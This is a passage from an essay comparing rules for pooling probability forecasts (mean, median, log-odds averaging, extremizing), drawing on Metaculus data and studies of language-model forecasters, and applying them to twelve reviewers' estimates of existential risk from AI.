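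Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's post, ran a larger comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The typical question had 78 forecasters, and nine out of ten had at least 34.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, equal weights | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
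| Median pool | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the differences between the rules are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule's Brier score by at least 0.013, while switching from the worst rule to the best improved it by 0.008 at most. Simon M concluded that the weights matter much more than the rule. Metaculus's own algorithm, which also uses forecasters' past accuracy, scored 0.110 on the 722 questions where it was available.

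In 1978 David Seaver had 11 four-person groups, each smaller than Carlsmith's panel, answer 100 general-knowledge questions. He found that averaging probabilities and averaging log odds did about equally well. Sevilla pointed out that the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules rarely differ much.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared only the mean and the median, using pools of 30 forecasts from a tournament. The median generally did better, which the paper attributes to its resistance to outliers.

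### Whether the crowds were underconfident

Mennen suggested that averaging log odds may have scored better because the crowd was underconfident, not because it is a better way to pool. When a crowd is underconfident, the events it calls 80% likely happen more than 80% of the time, so any rule that gives more extreme answers will improve its score. Averaging log odds usually gives more extreme answers than averaging probabilities. Mennen expected the advantage to disappear if both averages were extremized by the amount that gave each its best score.

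Sevilla tried extremizing on the Metaculus questions, with factors from 1 to 3. The two rules then tied on the Brier score, but log odds still did better on the logarithmic score. In a later run on 899 questions, extremizing improved the score for log odds from 0.370 to 0.350 at best, and the score for probabilities from 0.392 to 0.355. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.022 to 0.005, so Mennen's explanation seems to account for about three-quarters of it.

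However, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a plain average may need correcting even when every forecaster in it is well calibrated. If several people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons might justifiably say 80%. The plain average would then be too cautious, and a rule that gives more extreme answers would be better.

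The Metaculus community also became much better calibrated, going from 22% underconfident before 2020 to 4% afterwards by the site's own measure. On a more recent set of 330 questions, with recent forecasts weighted more, log odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094. Log odds still did best, but its lead over the median had almost disappeared.

Language models showed the opposite problem. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Some models could have seen the answers in their training data, so the main comparison used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313, the median 0.343, and the log-odds average did worse than both. Answering 50% every time would have beaten all three. The models gave confident answers that were often wrong, so the arithmetic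 mean did best of the three because it stayed closest to 50%.

Other recent tests on language models found smaller differences. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts from the same system on each of 1,610 questions, and the mean scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers averaging log odds, but calls this preference "empirical, not formal". One reason it gives is that failed runs, which the system records as 50%, distort the log-odds average less. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the plain average falls by about nine percentage points and the log-odds average by about four.

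The same property would be a disadvantage on Carlsmith's panel, because the answer most likely to be a mistake there, Anonymous 2's 0.001%, is far from 50%.

### Extremizing the reviewers' estimates

Extremizing greatly changes a pooled estimate that is already low. The table applies two extremizing factors from the debate over Metaculus to the twelve reviewers' estimates.

| Factor | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
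| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| 2.5 | 1.8% | 0.013% | 0.002% |

A factor of 2.5 would turn a risk of 1 in 77 into about 1 in 50,000, without any new evidence about AI. In Satopää and colleagues' data, the best-scoring factor was between about 1.2 and 3.9, so their results don't rule out either of these choices.

Sevilla and Simon M disagreed about whether extremizing improves forecasts of future questions. On the Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, which beat the other methods on recent questions. Simon M replied that some factor will always look good in hindsight unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and that a community that was no longer underconfident no longer needed the correction.

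It is fairer to choose the factor from past questions and test it on later ones. Simon M did this with a factor fitted to the previous 100 questions. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts did better than the ordinary log-odds average, but the difference was almost too small to see on a chart. Sevilla had estimated about a 70% chance that such a factor would do better over the next 100 questions, and Simon M offered to bet at those odds.

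A theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden later made Sevilla more favourable to extremizing. It gives a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, so nobody can adjust it to fit past results. The factor is designed to do as well as possible in the worst case, assuming that each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the last. Pooling with this factor scored 0.111 on the 899 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.116 for the ordinary log-odds average. For twelve people the factor is 1.64, which would lower the reviewers' 1.3% to 0.08%. Neyman thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

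*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves a weaker claim for a closely related way of averaging. When forecasters have different information, pushing the average slightly towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm. The paper also shows that extremizing doesn't always help. The factors in the table push the average much further than the small amount this result covers.

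The usual method also has a problem when the event may be rare, because it moves the pooled estimate away from 50%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain when a large shift of this kind is correct. If two people start from the same probability and then see independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied, which is the same as averaging their log odds and doubling the result. But this works only if they started at 50%. Otherwise, multiplying counts the starting odds twice, so the result has to be divided by them once.

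Neyman and Roughgarden's method also allows for a different starting point. Using 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes", improved its Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106, although nobody could have known the exact share in advance. For Carlsmith's reviewers, the choice of starting point can even reverse the direction of the correction:

| Assumed starting probability | Geometric-odds pool after a factor of 1.5 |
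| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.4% |

Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1% for a disaster of this kind would see the reviewers' 1.3% as evidence of danger, and extremizing would then push the estimate above 1.3%. There is no record of past cases to show which starting probability is right.

The reviewers also shared much of their evidence, because they were all responding to the same report. Tammet and colleagues show that when two people report the same evidence, the ordinary log-odds average is already correct. The case for extremizing this panel's average is therefore weak, and using a factor taken from Metaculus would make the answer look more precise than it is.

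### Answers below 1%

Simon M's script uses a grid from 1% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. Four of the twelve reviewers gave final answers below 1%. On that grid, their lowest possible answer would have been 1%, and the pooled estimates would have been quite different.

| | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers as given | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
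| Answers below 1% raised to 1% | 17.0% | 2.75% | 6.1% |

On the Metaculus grid, averaging the log odds would give 6.1%, above Carlsmith's own 5%. The drop from 6.1% to 1.3% comes entirely from distinctions below 1%, such as between Garfinkel's 0.4% and Thorstad's 0.00002%. The Metaculus results can't show whether such distinctions improve a forecast, so they support the 1.3% much less than they support averaging log odds in general.

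The reviewers' answers are also unusually far apart. A commenter asked Simon M to repeat the comparison on questions where forecasters disagreed widely, and expected the mean to do even worse on them. The published scores are averages over all the questions, so they mostly reflect questions where the rules gave similar answers.

### Small panels and missing track records

One unusual answer also hardly moves the pool when the crowd is large. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes four sets of questions that averaged between 369 and 1,301 answers per question, all from a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project. On Carlsmith's smaller panel, Thorstad's answer alone lowers the geometric-odds pool from 3.4% to 1.3%.

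The majority in those crowds was also on the right side of 50% for 90% to 96% of the questions, which helps to explain why extremizing has done well in forecasting tournaments. The same paper describes seven smaller sets of questions from researchers at MIT, with 18 to 51 answers each, where the majority was right on only 58% to 76% of questions. Extremizing those pools would have made many wrong answers worse.

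Weighting forecasters gave the most reliable improvement in the tests, and it also helped in a recent study of language models. Peng and colleagues checked how often the pooled forecast from each of 1,121 pairs of models was at least as accurate as the best single model in the pair's comparison group. That best model was never part of the pair. With equal weights, 6.2% of pairs met this standard using plain averages and 4.6% using log odds. When the weights were based on the models' results on other questions, picked at random from the same set, the figures rose to 28.1% and 7.5%.

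Nobody has a comparable set of scored forecasts for Carlsmith's reviewers. Recency is the only weighting a reader could copy from Metaculus. Giving double weight to the two latest reviewers, Lifland and Levinstein, would change the pools to 17.4%, 6.25% and 1.9%. The median more than doubles, but this reflects the small number of answers more than the value of recent ones. Later forecasters on Metaculus have often seen news that bears directly on the outcome, while Lifland and Levinstein were mostly judging the same arguments as the other reviewers.

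A record of accurate short-term forecasts might not help much either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the near-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. Weighting the participants by accuracy would therefore probably not have changed their pooled estimate of the risk much.

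### Rare events

The tournament is also one of the closer comparisons for rare events, since many of its near-term questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for pooling, but it doesn't show which rule is best. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast gets the best score, even if it was recklessly low, so a forecast of 0.002% would score better than one of 1.3% on every such question until one of the events occurred.

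It would take many comparable questions to show which pool is most accurate. Out of 100 events with the same true risk, about 17 would happen if the arithmetic pool (16.8%) were right, about three if the median (2.75%) were, and about one if the geometric-odds pool (1.3%) were. A hundred such questions could show that 16.8% was much too high, but they would probably not settle whether 2.75% was better than 1.3%. Brier scores would barely differ between those two estimates. If the true risk were 1.3%, a forecaster who said 2.75% would score only about 0.0002 worse on average, a twentieth of the gap between the median and log odds on Metaculus.

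The reviewers' own question is about a single event, with a deadline of 2070. If no catastrophe happens by then, Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% will score best on the panel, whether or not it was reasonable. If one does happen, people may not survive to score the estimates.
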